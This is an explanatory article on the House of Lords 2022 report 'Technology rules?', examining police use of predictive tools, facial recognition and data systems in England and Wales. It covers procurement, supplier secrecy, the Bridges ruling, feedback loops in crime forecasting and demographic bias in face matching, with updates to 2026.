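# The House of Lords report "Technology rules?" and its findings on police algorithms in England and Wales

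## What did the committee investigate, and what did it find police forces using?

*Technology rules? The advent of new technologies in the justice system*, published on 30 March 2022, is a report by the Justice and Home Affairs Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament. It covers the software that police forces and other justice bodies in England and Wales use to search records, match faces and forecast crime. The committee concluded that forces were adopting this software faster than anyone was checking it, and called the result "a new Wild West".

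Select committees in the unelected House of Lords are small cross-party groups of members who choose a subject, question witnesses, read written submissions and publish their conclusions. They can make recommendations but cannot change the law or instruct a police force. The government responds to their reports but can reject what they recommend. Computer Weekly's *Government rejects Lords police tech inquiry recommendations* reports that ministers turned down several of this committee's proposals, including a national standards body, new legislation and a public register of police algorithms.

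### The inquiry and its reach

The committee began work in April 2021 under Baroness Hamwee, a Liberal Democrat and former solicitor, and this was its first report. In May 2021 members chose to look at new technologies in the application of the law. According to *The inquiry and the Committee's work*, the report's section on method, the committee sent a call for evidence to more than 300 potentially interested parties that July, then read 55 written submissions and heard 20 witnesses. Members also attended a meeting of the ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police. The inquiry took ten months. When the Lords debated the report on 28 November 2022, Hamwee said that members had known little at the outset and, after some tuition, "confessed ourselves terrified". Her speech is in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Rules* (2022), a copy of the official record.

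The committee relied on testimony and had no force-by-force survey, so the report covers only the tools that witnesses knew about and chose to describe. The inquiry was limited to England and Wales because Scotland and Northern Ireland run their own police and courts. Members also heard about technologies used outside policing, including a Home Office algorithm that flags possible sham marriages and polygraph tests for sex offenders on parole. Most of the report concerns the police because, as Hamwee told the Lords, "that was where the evidence led us".

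England and Wales have 43 police forces, each with its own area and chief constable (in London, a commissioner). In most areas voters also elect a police and crime commissioner, who sets the force's priorities and holds the chief constable to account. In November 2021 evidence published by UK Parliament, one elected commissioner described drawing up the local police and crime plan with the chief constable, whose discretion over operations the law protects. That discretion includes the choice of technology. Lord Sharpe of Epsom, the Home Office minister who answered the November 2022 debate, said that chief constables "ultimately decide when and how to use new technologies" (Parallel Parliament). A force could therefore adopt a tool that its neighbour had rejected, and neither had to tell the other. The government has since decided to abolish the elected commissioners, and the decision drew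 support in the *Police Reform White Paper Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### What the tools do

An algorithm is a set of instructions for turning an input into an output, and an algorithmic tool is software that applies such instructions to data to sort, match, score or predict. For some tools, programmers write every rule. Others, such as facial recognition, use machine learning, in which developers give a program many examples and the program finds the patterns that separate one category from another.

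Miri Zilka, Adrian Weller and Detective Sergeant Laurence Cartwright gave the committee a classification that divides justice-system tools into data infrastructure, data analysis and risk prediction. Most of the tools the committee heard about fitted these categories. The part of the report that sets out the classification, *The rapid deployment of new technologies*, also gives examples of what each agency was doing.

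Data infrastructure, which records, stores, organises and searches data, includes the Child Abuse Image Database. Police forces and the National Crime Agency add the images they find, and officers use the collection to co-ordinate investigations and focus on identifying victims. Baroness Sanderson, a committee member who had worked on child abuse at the Home Office, told the Lords that a case with 10,000 images once took up to three days to review, but only an hour with the database. Another example is the "bot" that police bodies in eastern England built for vetting enquiries. It runs the procedural checks and passes the key information to an officer, who assesses it and decides.

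As an example of data analysis, the committee cited Avon and Somerset Police, whose officers used a program called Qlik Sense to explore data on screen. An officer who notices crime rising in an area can quickly see which types of offence are behind the increase and look at the details. Used this way, the software shows what has already happened, and the officer decides how to respond.

Risk prediction uses past data to estimate what will happen in a place or to a person. Its use by police is usually called predictive policing. For places, police use historic crime data to forecast when and where crime is more likely, and commanders use the forecasts to plan patrols. West Midlands Police has used forecast maps for knife crime since 2021 and for serious violence since 2022, according to the human rights organisation Amnesty International UK. For individuals, Durham Constabulary had a machine-learning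 tool that estimated how likely someone was to offend over the next two years.

The committee listed facial recognition separately, as a way of identifying people. A ministerial answer in StreetGuide's *Biometrics* (2024) describes two ways police use it. In retrospective facial recognition, the software compares a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with images police took of people they arrested, and returns results in minutes. In live facial recognition, a camera scans a crowd and the software immediately compares each face with a watchlist of wanted people. Both methods produce a possible match, and an officer must judge whether it is right and what to do next. Sharpe assured the Lords that the decision to arrest would always remain with the officer.

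The harm an error can cause varies considerably across these tools. A misleading trend chart may send a patrol to the wrong street, while a wrong face match can lead to the arrest of the wrong person. The public would learn little from a total number of "AI tools in policing" without a description of what each tool does and whom it affects.

### The diagnosis

The committee's central finding was about how freely and quickly police forces were adopting these tools. In the summary, much of which The Living Library's *Technology rules* reprints, members wrote that public bodies and all 43 forces were "free to individually commission whatever tools they like" or buy them from companies eager to enter a growing market. They said public awareness, government and legislation had not kept pace. Members were "taken aback" by tools "potentially being used without proper oversight". They were describing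 a lack of checks on adoption and did not claim to have measured how widespread it was.

The committee also complained that tools were spreading without a national plan. According to UK Parliament's *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights* (2022), vendors made claims that nobody had tested, and most public bodies lacked the expertise and resources to run evaluations. Suppliers withheld details, citing commercial confidentiality. The tools could harm people's rights, including by using records from heavily policed areas to make forecasts that send more police there. Officers tended to believe the computer, which the committee attributed to "a culture of deference towards new technologies" (quoted in the Law Gazette). More than 30 public bodies and programmes were involved in oversight, and members could not establish who was responsible for what.

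The committee accepted that the tools could help prevent crime, save time and give officers insights they would otherwise lack. It also recorded the view that using them well might increase trust in the rule of law. The Serious Fraud Office told members that machine learning had pre-screened several thousand documents and saved up to two years. Some of the evidence came from interested parties. Avon and Somerset Police vouched for its own analytics, and SAS, which sells analytical tools, argued that they give law enforcement "a scientific basis". The committee did not want the tools abandoned, but it thought their benefits depended on safeguards.

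Ministers thought the report had understated the technologies' benefits, and their written response emphasised the Child Abuse Image Database. Sanderson agreed that the database had been "game-changing" but said it would be misleading to present it as the norm. The Home Office had helped to develop it with the police and industry, piloted it, and then introduced it in every force. She said that a single force usually bought technology on its own in an opaque market.

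### Why nobody could count the tools

In 2022, nobody could say how many algorithmic tools the police were using. There was no central register. *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies*, from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, records that departments, public bodies and forces had no systematic obligation to disclose what they used. Anyone who wanted the national picture would have had to ask all 43 forces, and some might not have answered.

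The government took a first step towards a list in November 2021, when it launched what is now the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format in which public bodies record how they use algorithmic tools. Amsterdam and Helsinki had already introduced registers, according to Data in government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021), an official blog post about the launch. The British standard was voluntary, so no police force had to take part. Hamwee understood that Thames Valley Police was involved with it, as was the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

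The committee wanted participation to become mandatory and the standard to cover every advanced algorithm that public bodies use to apply the law when the result has implications for individuals. This would in effect have created a register, a public list of the tools in use, who uses them and for what. Members argued mainly that Parliament, journalists, academics and the people affected cannot challenge a tool if they cannot find out where police are using it. Sanderson said that without a register, "it is impossible to know who is using what, how and to whom". Hamwee thought a register would also help the police, since forces wanted to exchange information about what worked and what did not.

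Sharpe replied that transparency was "not optional" but that fixed rules were a poor way to achieve it because the technologies and their uses were too varied. He said mandated rules could restrict what the public learned and risked turning transparency into "a tick-box exercise". He added that disclosure was pointless if people could not understand it.

This argument has some merit against a long compulsory form, which a police force could complete without helping the reader understand anything. It does not address the more basic complaint. A plain list of which forces use which tools can be useful without explaining any of them well, because a defence lawyer or reporter can use it to work out what to ask about. A compulsory entry also would not have stopped a force from publishing something fuller alongside it.

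### The tools in use by late 2026

The best count of forces that have used predictive tools comes from the campaign group Amnesty International UK. It found in its 2025 report *Automated Racism* that at least 33 forces, almost three-quarters of those in the United Kingdom, had used systems to predict crime or score risk. Of these, 32 had used tools that assess places and 11 had used tools that assess individuals, so ten had used both.

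Amnesty's total of 33 counts police forces, not separate programs, and covers the whole UK, so it does not mean 33 of the 43 forces that the Lords examined. Because Amnesty counted forces that "have used" these systems, the total may include some that have since dropped them. It is a minimum for how many forces have tried prediction, and weaker evidence of how many rely on it today. The category is also broad, ranging from hotspot maps to Greater Manchester Police's profiling of suspected gang members. Amnesty wants these systems banned and its writing reflects that, but the count does not depend on that view. Amnesty International UK's *Interactive Map* lets anyone enter a postcode to see whether the local force uses such technology, and which kind. The map is close to the public list that ministers declined to require, but it covers only this class of tool.

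Facial recognition was already widespread in 2022. Sharpe told the Lords that all forces used it retrospectively, and that South Wales Police made around 100 identifications a month. He named only South Wales and the Metropolitan Police as using it live, and said various trials had led to a total of 70 arrests. By 2026 the government was paying for a national fleet. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported a plan for 50 live facial recognition vans available to every force, a five-fold increase, along with £26 million for a national facial recognition system. In June 2026 the government promised 40 more units, "tripling current capacity", in its announcement *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. Both plans add 40, but the first implies a starting fleet of ten and the second about 20, perhaps because "units" covers more than vans or because the fleet had grown in between.

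Police use of algorithms has also grown recently in desk work. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), a notice from the equivalent committee in the elected House of Commons, mentions software that copies details from crime reports into police databases, and AI that triages non-emergency calls, takes notes and transcribes. The government is spending £16.5 million on modernising contact with the public, including tools that transcribe calls and link related crime reports. It has also set up PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million over three years, which will pilot tools for sorting and summarising digital evidence in up to ten forces, then extend the work to all forces in 2027. The government highlights a kidnapping case in which 800 hours of footage took three hours to review, but one trial that it selected doesn't show the average result. Police are also developing tools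 with the American data company Palantir that would let investigators use AI on the contents of mobile phones, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026).

These uses are not neutral, although they sound milder than a risk score. Triage affects how quickly a caller gets help, and a summary of evidence affects what an investigator reads next. Official concern has also shifted since 2022, when the Lords feared unchecked adoption. In its Police Reform White Paper of January 2026, the government complained that adoption was patchy and proposed to buy technology centrally. The Home Affairs Committee was still asking how forces were adopting artificial intelligence when it opened its inquiry on 25 November 2026.

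Little has changed for the police on the register. The Open Government Partnership explains that the transparency standard became mandatory for central government departments, but a speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill Debate* pointed out that it does not cover police forces. Even the bodies it covers were slow to add entries. Computer Weekly reported a complaint by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones that public bodies had published only six records since the launch; the government answered that departments had completed more since the standard became mandatory. That record gives little support to the argument that voluntary disclosure would be enough. The journalist Michael Edgar reported that the Lords committee asked again for mandatory registration in a later letter on live facial recognition. *Demand Limits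 on Police AI*, a 2026 petition from the civil liberties group Liberty, lists full transparency from the police as its first demand.

PoliceAI may change this. In June 2026 the government promised a public registry of AI tools in use across policing, with a first version by the autumn, and *New AI centre to free up frontline time*, from the National Police Chiefs' Council, gave the same timetable. The government's announcement makes PoliceAI responsible for publishing the registry but does not require individual forces to declare their tools. The registry would also cover "AI tools", while the committee wanted it to cover all advanced algorithms with implications for individuals, so a crime map or scoring formula that nobody labels as AI could be left off. If forces need not report, a blank entry could mean that a force has no such tool or that it has not declared one.

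## How did police forces buy and test these tools, and what did suppliers hide?

Police forces usually got algorithmic tools the same way they got other software. A supplier pitched the tool, the force agreed a contract, officers tried it out, and it came into everyday use. The committee found problems at each step, which generally began with claims that the force could not check.

### The sales pitch

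The cybersecurity company NCC Group told the committee that suppliers' claims about machine learning products were often unproven or not independently verified. Baroness Sanderson read out this evidence in the Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Other witnesses gave examples on 19 October 2021, as transcribed in the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021). Liam Owens, whose company Semantics 21 sells software for identifying victims in child abuse images, said that some vendors advertised 97% accuracy at detecting such images. He thought this was impossible with the available data and suggested that such a figure might come from a controlled test on 100 people. David Lewis, a former deputy chief constable of Dorset, recalled suppliers marketing "vapourware", showing him only a few screen grabs of a product that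 did not yet exist.

Owens also had technology to sell. He said that forces using new technologies, including his own, had cut a backlog of devices from fourteen months to ten weeks. Later in the session he said the reduction was from fourteen months to ten months. He may have been referring to different forces, but a buyer would need to know which ones and what else they had changed at the time.

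Some suppliers made it easy to skip such questions by charging nothing at first, which removed the usual need to justify the spending. Elizabeth Joh, an American law professor, described companies giving US police departments body-worn cameras free for a year and keeping the footage in their own data stores. By the end of the year, a department had so much video there that it had to keep paying for the software to view it, according to Computer Weekly's *Procuring law enforcement tech needs greater scrutiny*. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, believed that the Japanese company NEC had done something similar in Britain, approaching police forces and initially supplying live facial recognition at little or no cost.

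### The buyer and the contract

Lewis said many senior officers lacked confidence in this small, complicated market. He said forces with access to a regional purchasing team generally followed the rules, but he was more worried about deals that grew out of a personal relationship between an officer and a company. The government had published guidelines on buying AI, but Sandra Wachter, an Oxford researcher on the law and ethics of AI, found them too vague to help. They included advice to set objectives and think about equality, she said, but nothing on what anyone should "do differently on Monday".

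The policing minister, Kit Malthouse, accepted in evidence to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee that forces varied in their ability to assess and buy technology (*New technologies and the application of the law*, 2022, transcript for 12 January). He volunteered the example of Greater Manchester Police, whose internal software, iOPS, had become "a terrible problem and a headache". Even so, he did not want the government to step in early: "We have to allow them to fail before we jump on everything." That approach is defensible when a failed experiment mainly harms the force, but when a tool picks out suspects, its failure also harms members of the public.

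Baroness Hamwee wanted to read a typical contract, mainly to find out who owned the data that went into a tool and the results it produced. The committee never obtained one because of commercial confidentiality, so members could not judge how well forces protected themselves. Lewis said a careful buyer pays in stages, has users test the product before accepting it, and includes clauses that let the force withdraw. These precautions are ordinary in software purchasing, but they help only if the force knows what a successful test would look like.

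### Trials without a standard

The committee found "much enthusiasm" for new technology but no matching commitment to evaluating whether it worked, according to Computer Weekly's *Overhaul of UK police tech needed to prevent abuse*. Members contrasted policing with medicine, where researchers have an established method for running trials. Tech Monitor reported that AI tools used in criminal justice did not have to meet any minimum scientific or ethical standard before use. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, had already called for a standard process for developing, testing and evaluating police models, in a study covered by ITPro's *"Crucial" oversight needed for police AI use*.

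Karen Yeung, a professor at Birmingham Law School, had studied police trials of live facial recognition in several European countries. She described them on 12 October 2021, in another session published as the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021). She said police in Germany and France recruited volunteers, so the testers knew who had walked past the camera and could count the faces that the software missed. The Metropolitan Police instead looked for real suspects among passers-by, so nobody could say how many wanted people had gone past unnoticed. The force also changed its methods between trials, which made the results hard to combine.

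Yeung went too far in saying there was no data on missed faces. Carlo told the same hearing that the Metropolitan Police had run an evaluation with its own officers, and that the software was less likely to recognise the women correctly. The force could only have learned this by knowing who was in front of the camera.

The two witnesses' figures also show how a supplier can make software look more accurate by choosing which error rate to advertise. Yeung said that the London trials had scanned about 500,000 faces and led to nine or ten arrests. Carlo counted 11 correct matches and said that 93% of all matches were false. Together, these figures imply roughly 150 false alerts, or about three for every 10,000 faces. A supplier could therefore truthfully say that the software almost never raised a false alarm about a passer-by, even though nearly all its alerts were wrong. A force needs the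 rate per face scanned to estimate how many people in a crowd it will disturb, and the share of alerts that are false to tell officers how far to trust an alert.

### Secrecy and the Bridges case

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires police forces to consider how their actions affect people with protected characteristics such as race and sex. To do that for a facial recognition system, a force needs to know whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The supplier may hold much of the relevant information, including the faces it used to train the software, and may regard it as a trade secret. The Metropolitan Police told the committee that suppliers had been reluctant to share information for this reason.

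The Court of Appeal had already dealt with this conflict in the case of Ed Bridges, a Liberal Democrat councillor. South Wales Police twice used live facial recognition in Cardiff when he was there, in December 2017 and March 2018, according to *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable South Wales Police* (2020), an article from the barristers' chambers Deka Chambers. New Law Journal's *Surveillance technology unlawful* (2020) reports that he was shopping on one occasion and at an anti-arms protest on the other. The system, AFR Locate, deleted the image of anyone who did not match the watchlist.

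With Liberty's support, Bridges applied for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. The Divisional Court ruled against him, holding that the force had complied with human rights and data protection law. 5 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal gives important judgment concerning the use of facial recognition* (2020) describes the case as the first in the world on police use of the technology. On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds, according to Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020).

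One of the successful grounds concerned the right to private life. The state may interfere with that right only "in accordance with the law", which requires rules clear enough to limit what officials can do. The rules in South Wales gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to put the cameras. The court also found that the force had breached data protection law and the equality duty. It did not find the scanning disproportionate or ban the technology. Lord Sharpe, the Home Office minister, later called the case "a compliance failure by South Wales Police" and said that the court had confirmed a legal basis for live facial recognition.

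The difficulty with the equality duty was that NEC would not release the details needed to test its software for bias. Yeung told the committee that NEC had given an assurance that its training data was representative, but that neither the court nor the police saw the data. The judges thought NEC's position might be commercially understandable, but held that it did not allow a public authority "to discharge its own, non-delegable, duty". A non-delegable duty cannot be handed to somebody else, so a supplier's word is not enough. The ruling left the force responsible for meeting the duty but did not oblige NEC to release the information, which gives forces good reason to agree on access before they sign a contract.

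Suppliers can open their tools to scrutiny without publishing everything. Yeung wanted independent evaluators to examine the training data and the model in confidence. Lewis pointed out that the police already bring in vetted outsiders to scrutinise covert tactics and could do the same for trade secrets. Owens said he would explain how his algorithms worked up to the point where a competitor could copy them. In Computer Weekly's *AI researcher says police tech suppliers are hostile to transparency*, Wachter said that "not everybody needs to know everything, but the right people need to know enough." She advised forces to use their purchasing power and treat a refusal to disclose as a warning sign. But a single force buying a niche product may not have much of that power, especially if the supplier has other customers who ask fewer questions.

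### What a proper test of Durham's tool would involve

Evaluating a system takes more than access to it. Durham Constabulary's tool for predicting offending, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, illustrates what else a tester has to settle.

Anyone testing a tool that predicts reoffending must decide what counts as offending. Many crimes are never reported, and many reported crimes never lead to a conviction. Yeung said that developers use arrests as a substitute for offending, and that an honest label for their tools would be "re-arrest predictors". A tool can be good at predicting arrests partly because it has learned whom the police tend to arrest. Testing it against later arrests would then make it look accurate without showing that it had identified the more dangerous people.

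Testers also need to check the inputs. Carlo said that Durham's tool included postcode data among its inputs. A postcode can be a fair guide to income or ethnicity, so a tester would want to compare the model's accuracy, and the mix of people it rated as high risk, with and without the postcode.

Police forces must also choose which of two errors matters more: rating someone as dangerous who does nothing, or rating someone as safe who commits a serious offence. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 will seriously offend. A tool that rates everybody as safe is right 90% of the time but useless. Another tool flags 200 people, including 80 of the 100 future offenders. It makes 140 mistakes (120 false alarms and 20 misses), so its accuracy is only 86%, yet many police officers would prefer it. Developers can build this preference into a model by giving one kind of error more weight during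 training. Statistics cannot determine how many people the police should wrongly treat as dangerous to catch one more offender, and suppliers should not make that decision.

The test also has to use people whose records were not used in training, since a program can do well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones. Even then, Wachter warned, testers can observe only what happens after the decision that was actually made. If a court keeps someone in prison because of a high score, nobody finds out whether that person would have offended. One way round this is to record the tool's forecasts for a period without showing them to anyone who makes decisions. That would measure how accurate the forecasts are, but not how useful. Carlo had the impression that Durham's officers were still using their own judgment, so an evaluator would also have to compare their decisions with and without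 the tool.

Few of the 43 forces could do all of this for each product they bought, and repeating the technical parts 43 times would be wasteful.

### "Evaluate centrally, procure locally"

The committee proposed that a national body set minimum scientific standards, certify each new product against them and audit how forces used it. Each force would then choose from the certified products. Hamwee compared the arrangement to the kitemark, the British Standards Institution's symbol for products that meet its standards. Other members cited the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses medicines for the health service.

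The government was not persuaded. It wrote in its response, quoted by Computer Weekly, that certification could "create false confidence and be prohibitively costly". Sharpe added in the Lords that bad actors could game a certificate and that forces might hide behind one. He said responsibility had to stay with the force because whether a use is necessary and proportionate depends on the circumstances.

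Hamwee did not dispute that last point. She said that officers would still have to assess each deployment. The *Bridges* judgment supports her, because a force that cannot delegate its duty to NEC could not delegate it to a certifier either. But a certifier could give the force evidence, which South Wales Police lacked. Forces without certificates were relying on sales claims, which also weakens the argument about false confidence. The government already certified some police equipment. Malthouse told the committee that he was regularly asked to approve new speed cameras after testing. He wanted to reserve that treatment for mature technologies, so as not to stifle new ones.

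The worry about gaming deserves more weight, and Hamwee raised a version of it. She recalled a workshop where someone mentioned thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects after doctors prescribed it to pregnant women in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The workshop's lesson was that a product has to face the right test, because a company can use a pass on the wrong one as a defence when people sue. Wachter's research suggests that this could easily happen with police software. She and her colleagues examined 20 tests for bias in machine learning and concluded that 13 did not meet the standards of equality law in Britain and the European Union. A national body that adopted one of the 13 could approve products that still left a force in breach of its duties.

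Owens told the committee that small companies improve their products by working with police forces, and that a rigid list of approved tools would shut them out before they had anything ready to approve. Wachter replied that research and deployment are separate, and that rules on deployment need not restrict research. This distinction works well for software that sorts files the police already hold, but it is harder to maintain for live facial recognition, where the London "trials" involved real arrests. A certification scheme would need a category for supervised trials, with limits on what officers could do with the results.

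### What the Child Abuse Image Database proves

The Child Abuse Image Database, ministers' favourite example of success, is not conclusive evidence for their position. It was a national project that the Home Office piloted first, which is closer to what the committee wanted than to 43 forces buying tools separately. It was also large, with about 110 million records and a cost of nearly £40 million, according to Owens. Its main job is to recognise images that police have already seen, which is easier to check than a forecast because an officer can look at the image and see whether the match is right.

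Other national projects have fallen short, and even Owens, who supported the database, complained that suppliers had to pay an American organisation to connect to it. He also described a Home Office project whose backers had promised in 2018 that police would never again have to grade an abuse image by hand, but officers were still doing so in 2021. ITPro's *Robot dogs won't save policing* reports that the Home Office spent £10 million on a system to predict gun and knife crime, but never used it because someone found a flaw in the training data before officers received its predictions.

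### Does central buying mean central testing?

In 2022 a minister who wanted police forces to buy together mostly had to persuade them. The government's 2026 reforms, which include a National Police Service, would change that. According to RUSI's *Police.AI*, the service would merge several national bodies and give policing a "single home" for procurement and for digital, data and technology policy. This goes further than the committee, which wanted forces to keep choosing their own products.

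A national buyer could employ specialists and refuse to sign until a supplier let independent testers into its system, advantages that Durham and Dorset never had. But the committee's slogan was for central evaluation, with purchasing left to the forces, and the government has so far been clearer about centralising purchasing. If a national body buys tools without testing them, a mistake that would once have affected one force could affect all 43. Lewis saw another problem with the Home Office buying on behalf of the police, because it would be spending forces' money without answering to them. He preferred a policing body, with plenty of independent scrutiny.

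Campaigners have focused on the same gap. Liberty wants the government to fund new tools only when a force can show that they are effective, safe and compatible with people's rights. *AI in policing*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, warns that AI companies' commercial interests still largely determine the technical standards. PoliceAI could do the testing, and its planned pilots are an improvement on what the committee found. But the pilots will only be real tests if bad results can stop the national rollout, which is harder now that the government has already scheduled it for 2027.

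## How could the tools harm people's rights, and would a human user catch the errors?

The committee concluded that the new technologies posed "a real and current risk to human rights and to the rule of law", Computer Weekly reported. Its evidence concerned discrimination, privacy and protest, and fair trials. Ministers replied that officers and courts, not computers, would make the important decisions, but that is a safeguard only if the officer notices when the computer is wrong.

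### The "vicious circle" in crime forecasts

Developers train forecasting tools on the crimes that police have recorded, and those records depend partly on where officers were. The committee said this could create a "vicious circle", in which officers patrol the areas the tool picks out, detect more of the crime there, and so make those areas look worse in the next forecast.

Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month. A force with 100 patrols sends 60 to the first district and 40 to the second, and each patrol detects half an offence on average. The records therefore show 30 offences in the first district and 20 in the second, although the true figures are equal. If the force then allocates patrols in proportion to each month's records, it will send 60 and 40 every month. The gap does not grow, but the original mistake never shows up in the data. If commanders instead send 80 patrols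 to whichever district ranks higher and 20 to the other, the records become 40 and 10, and the first district appears to have four times as much crime as the second.

The loop weakens when crimes reach the records without a patrol. If victims in each district also report 40 offences that no officer saw, the first month's records show 70 and 60 offences. A force that allocates patrols in proportion would then send about 54 to the first district, and about 51 the month after, so the split moves back towards equality. The 80-patrol rule would still go wrong, because the first district would stay top with 80 recorded offences to the other's 50. Burglary, which victims often report, is therefore safer to forecast than drug possession, which officers mostly find by searching people. However, victims' reports correct the records imperfectly if people in one district trust the police less and call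 them less often.

*To predict and serve?* (Kristian Lum and William Isaac, 2016) applied a commercial forecasting algorithm to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It estimated that drug use was similar across racial groups, but that the forecasts would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Danielle Ensign and colleagues, 2018) used a mathematical model to show how forecasts can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. In the model, reports from the public reduce this effect but don't remove it.

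A randomised trial in Los Angeles, published by Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues in 2018, found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests when officers followed an algorithm's forecasts instead of a human analyst's. Brantingham had co-founded the company that sold the software, but the result is still useful evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed than the existing method did. It cannot show that the existing method was fair, since the analysts also worked from police records.

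Some American cities have also moved away from predictive policing. Elizabeth Joh told the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee in September 2021 that Los Angeles had stepped back from some predictive programmes after audits found inconsistent use, and that a small Californian city that was among the first to adopt such software had become the first to ban it. In Britain, Amnesty made the feedback loop a central complaint in its 2025 survey of police forces, according to Computer Weekly.

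Better data would not remove every form of discrimination. In the Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Paddick pointed out that police could forecast common crimes in poor neighbourhoods while leaving high-value fraud alone. Even a perfectly accurate burglary map would direct police towards some offenders and away from others. Colin Gavaghan, who chaired an expert panel advising the New Zealand police, warned the committee that an apparently objective process could make old prejudices harder to see. He also said that the tools should be compared with real human decision-makers, who have many flaws of their own.

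### The Gangs Matrix

The Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix was a database of suspected gang members, each with a score for the risk of violence. After concerns that it included people who posed little or no risk, the Mayor of London ordered a review. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2022) cites press reports that the review led to the removal of about 1,000 young Black men's names.

The Information Commissioner's Office found in 2018 that the Metropolitan Police's use of the matrix broke data protection law. In November 2022 the force accepted that it had operated the matrix unlawfully, settling a legal challenge backed by Liberty. It stopped using the matrix in February 2024 and replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment.

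Officers used their judgment throughout, supplying the intelligence and deciding whom to add to the matrix, so the danger did not come from a machine acting alone. A score can make a weak suspicion look like a finding, especially to someone who did not see the original intelligence. The removals came after an outside review, years after the force had started the list, and not because officers using it had noticed that so many names did not belong there.

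### Is facial recognition biased?

Facial recognition can discriminate by misidentifying people from some groups more often than people from others. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a possible match if the score passes a threshold. Police choose the threshold, and a lower one finds more of the people they are looking for but also produces more false matches.

Lord Sharpe, citing the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, told peers in November 2022 that the algorithm used by South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police showed "almost indetectable bias". His assurance did not cover whatever software other forces used for retrospective searches. A laboratory result also does not show how an algorithm will perform with a particular threshold, camera and watchlist.

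In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published tests of the two forces' NEC software with about 400 volunteers. With a threshold of 0.6 and a watchlist of 10,000, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist and raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts by ethnicity or sex at that setting. At lower thresholds, Black people accounted for a disproportionate share of false alerts.

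Sharpe's claim therefore holds up reasonably well for live facial recognition at a high threshold, although a test that produces very few errors can miss a real difference between groups. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police recorded ten false alerts among more than three million faces, a far lower rate than in its early trials. Eight of the ten involved Black people. Ten alerts are too few to establish bias, and the result also depends on who walked past the cameras, but it is a good reason to keep tracking false alerts by ethnicity.

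The results for retrospective searches were much worse. The Police National Database, which forces share, used software from a different supplier. In results the Home Office published in December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory reported how often this software, at one of its lower settings, produced a false match for someone who was not in the database. The rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. It was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

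The threshold was also a policy choice. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police leaders had learned of the problem in September 2024 and raised the threshold to reduce it. They reversed the decision the following month after forces complained about losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been useful, but to get them back, the police returned to a setting that they knew made far more mistakes with some groups.

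The government said it had bought a replacement algorithm. Home Office minister Lord Hanson told peers that the existing one "needs to be examined" and that he had asked the police inspectorate for an urgent report, according to Parallel Parliament's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2025).

### Privacy and protest

Even a perfectly accurate live facial recognition system must scan everybody who walks past to find the few people on its watchlist. Karen Yeung told the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee that this reversed the presumption that people can go about their lawful business without the state disturbing them. She added that many of those arrested in the London trials were wanted for very trivial offences.

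The watchlists could also reach well beyond wanted criminals. Silkie Carlo described a Remembrance Sunday deployment in which the Metropolitan Police looked for people with mental health problems who were not wanted for arrest. Their names came from a unit that monitors fixations on public figures. She also said police in South Wales had put protesters on watchlists for intelligence purposes. Her evidence about the lists is more troubling than an error rate, because more accurate software would only find these people more reliably.

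Baroness Hallett, a former judge, pressed Carlo on the benefits of facial recognition. She knew of very serious crimes in which facial recognition evidence from surveillance cameras had helped to prove guilt. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, raised the Salisbury poisoning, where public camera footage helped trace the suspects' movements. Carlo replied that searching for one suspect's face after a crime was "light years away" from scanning everyone in a street. She could see a use for such searches if Parliament regulated them, but wanted street scanning banned.

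One concern is that people will stay away from protests if they think the police will identify them. The University of Essex's *Technology and our rights* (2019) adds that surveillance may discourage people from exploring new ideas or challenging the status quo. Privacy International (2026) makes a similar argument about the freedoms of expression, assembly and association in the European Convention on Human Rights. This effect is hard to measure because researchers cannot easily count the people who stay away. Baroness Shackleton pointed out to Carlo that criminals who stay at home because of the cameras are also hard to count.

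In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found against Russia in a case where the authorities had used facial recognition to identify a man who travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist. A peer cited the judgment in a Lords debate on protest (Parallel Parliament, *Peaceful Protests Debate*, 2024). The judgment establishes that using the technology to identify a peaceful protester can itself violate the Convention, even if the software picks the right person, though it does not outlaw every British deployment.

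### Contesting the computer in court

A defendant might first have trouble finding out that police used an algorithmic tool. In the *Equality* section of its report, which also covers fair trials, the committee quotes Joh's warning that several technologies may have contributed to identifying one suspect. The defence cannot challenge the use of a number plate reader or a face search if it does not know that police used one. English law requires prosecutors to disclose material that might help the defence, but disclosure depends on investigators recording which tools they used and recognising why that information matters.

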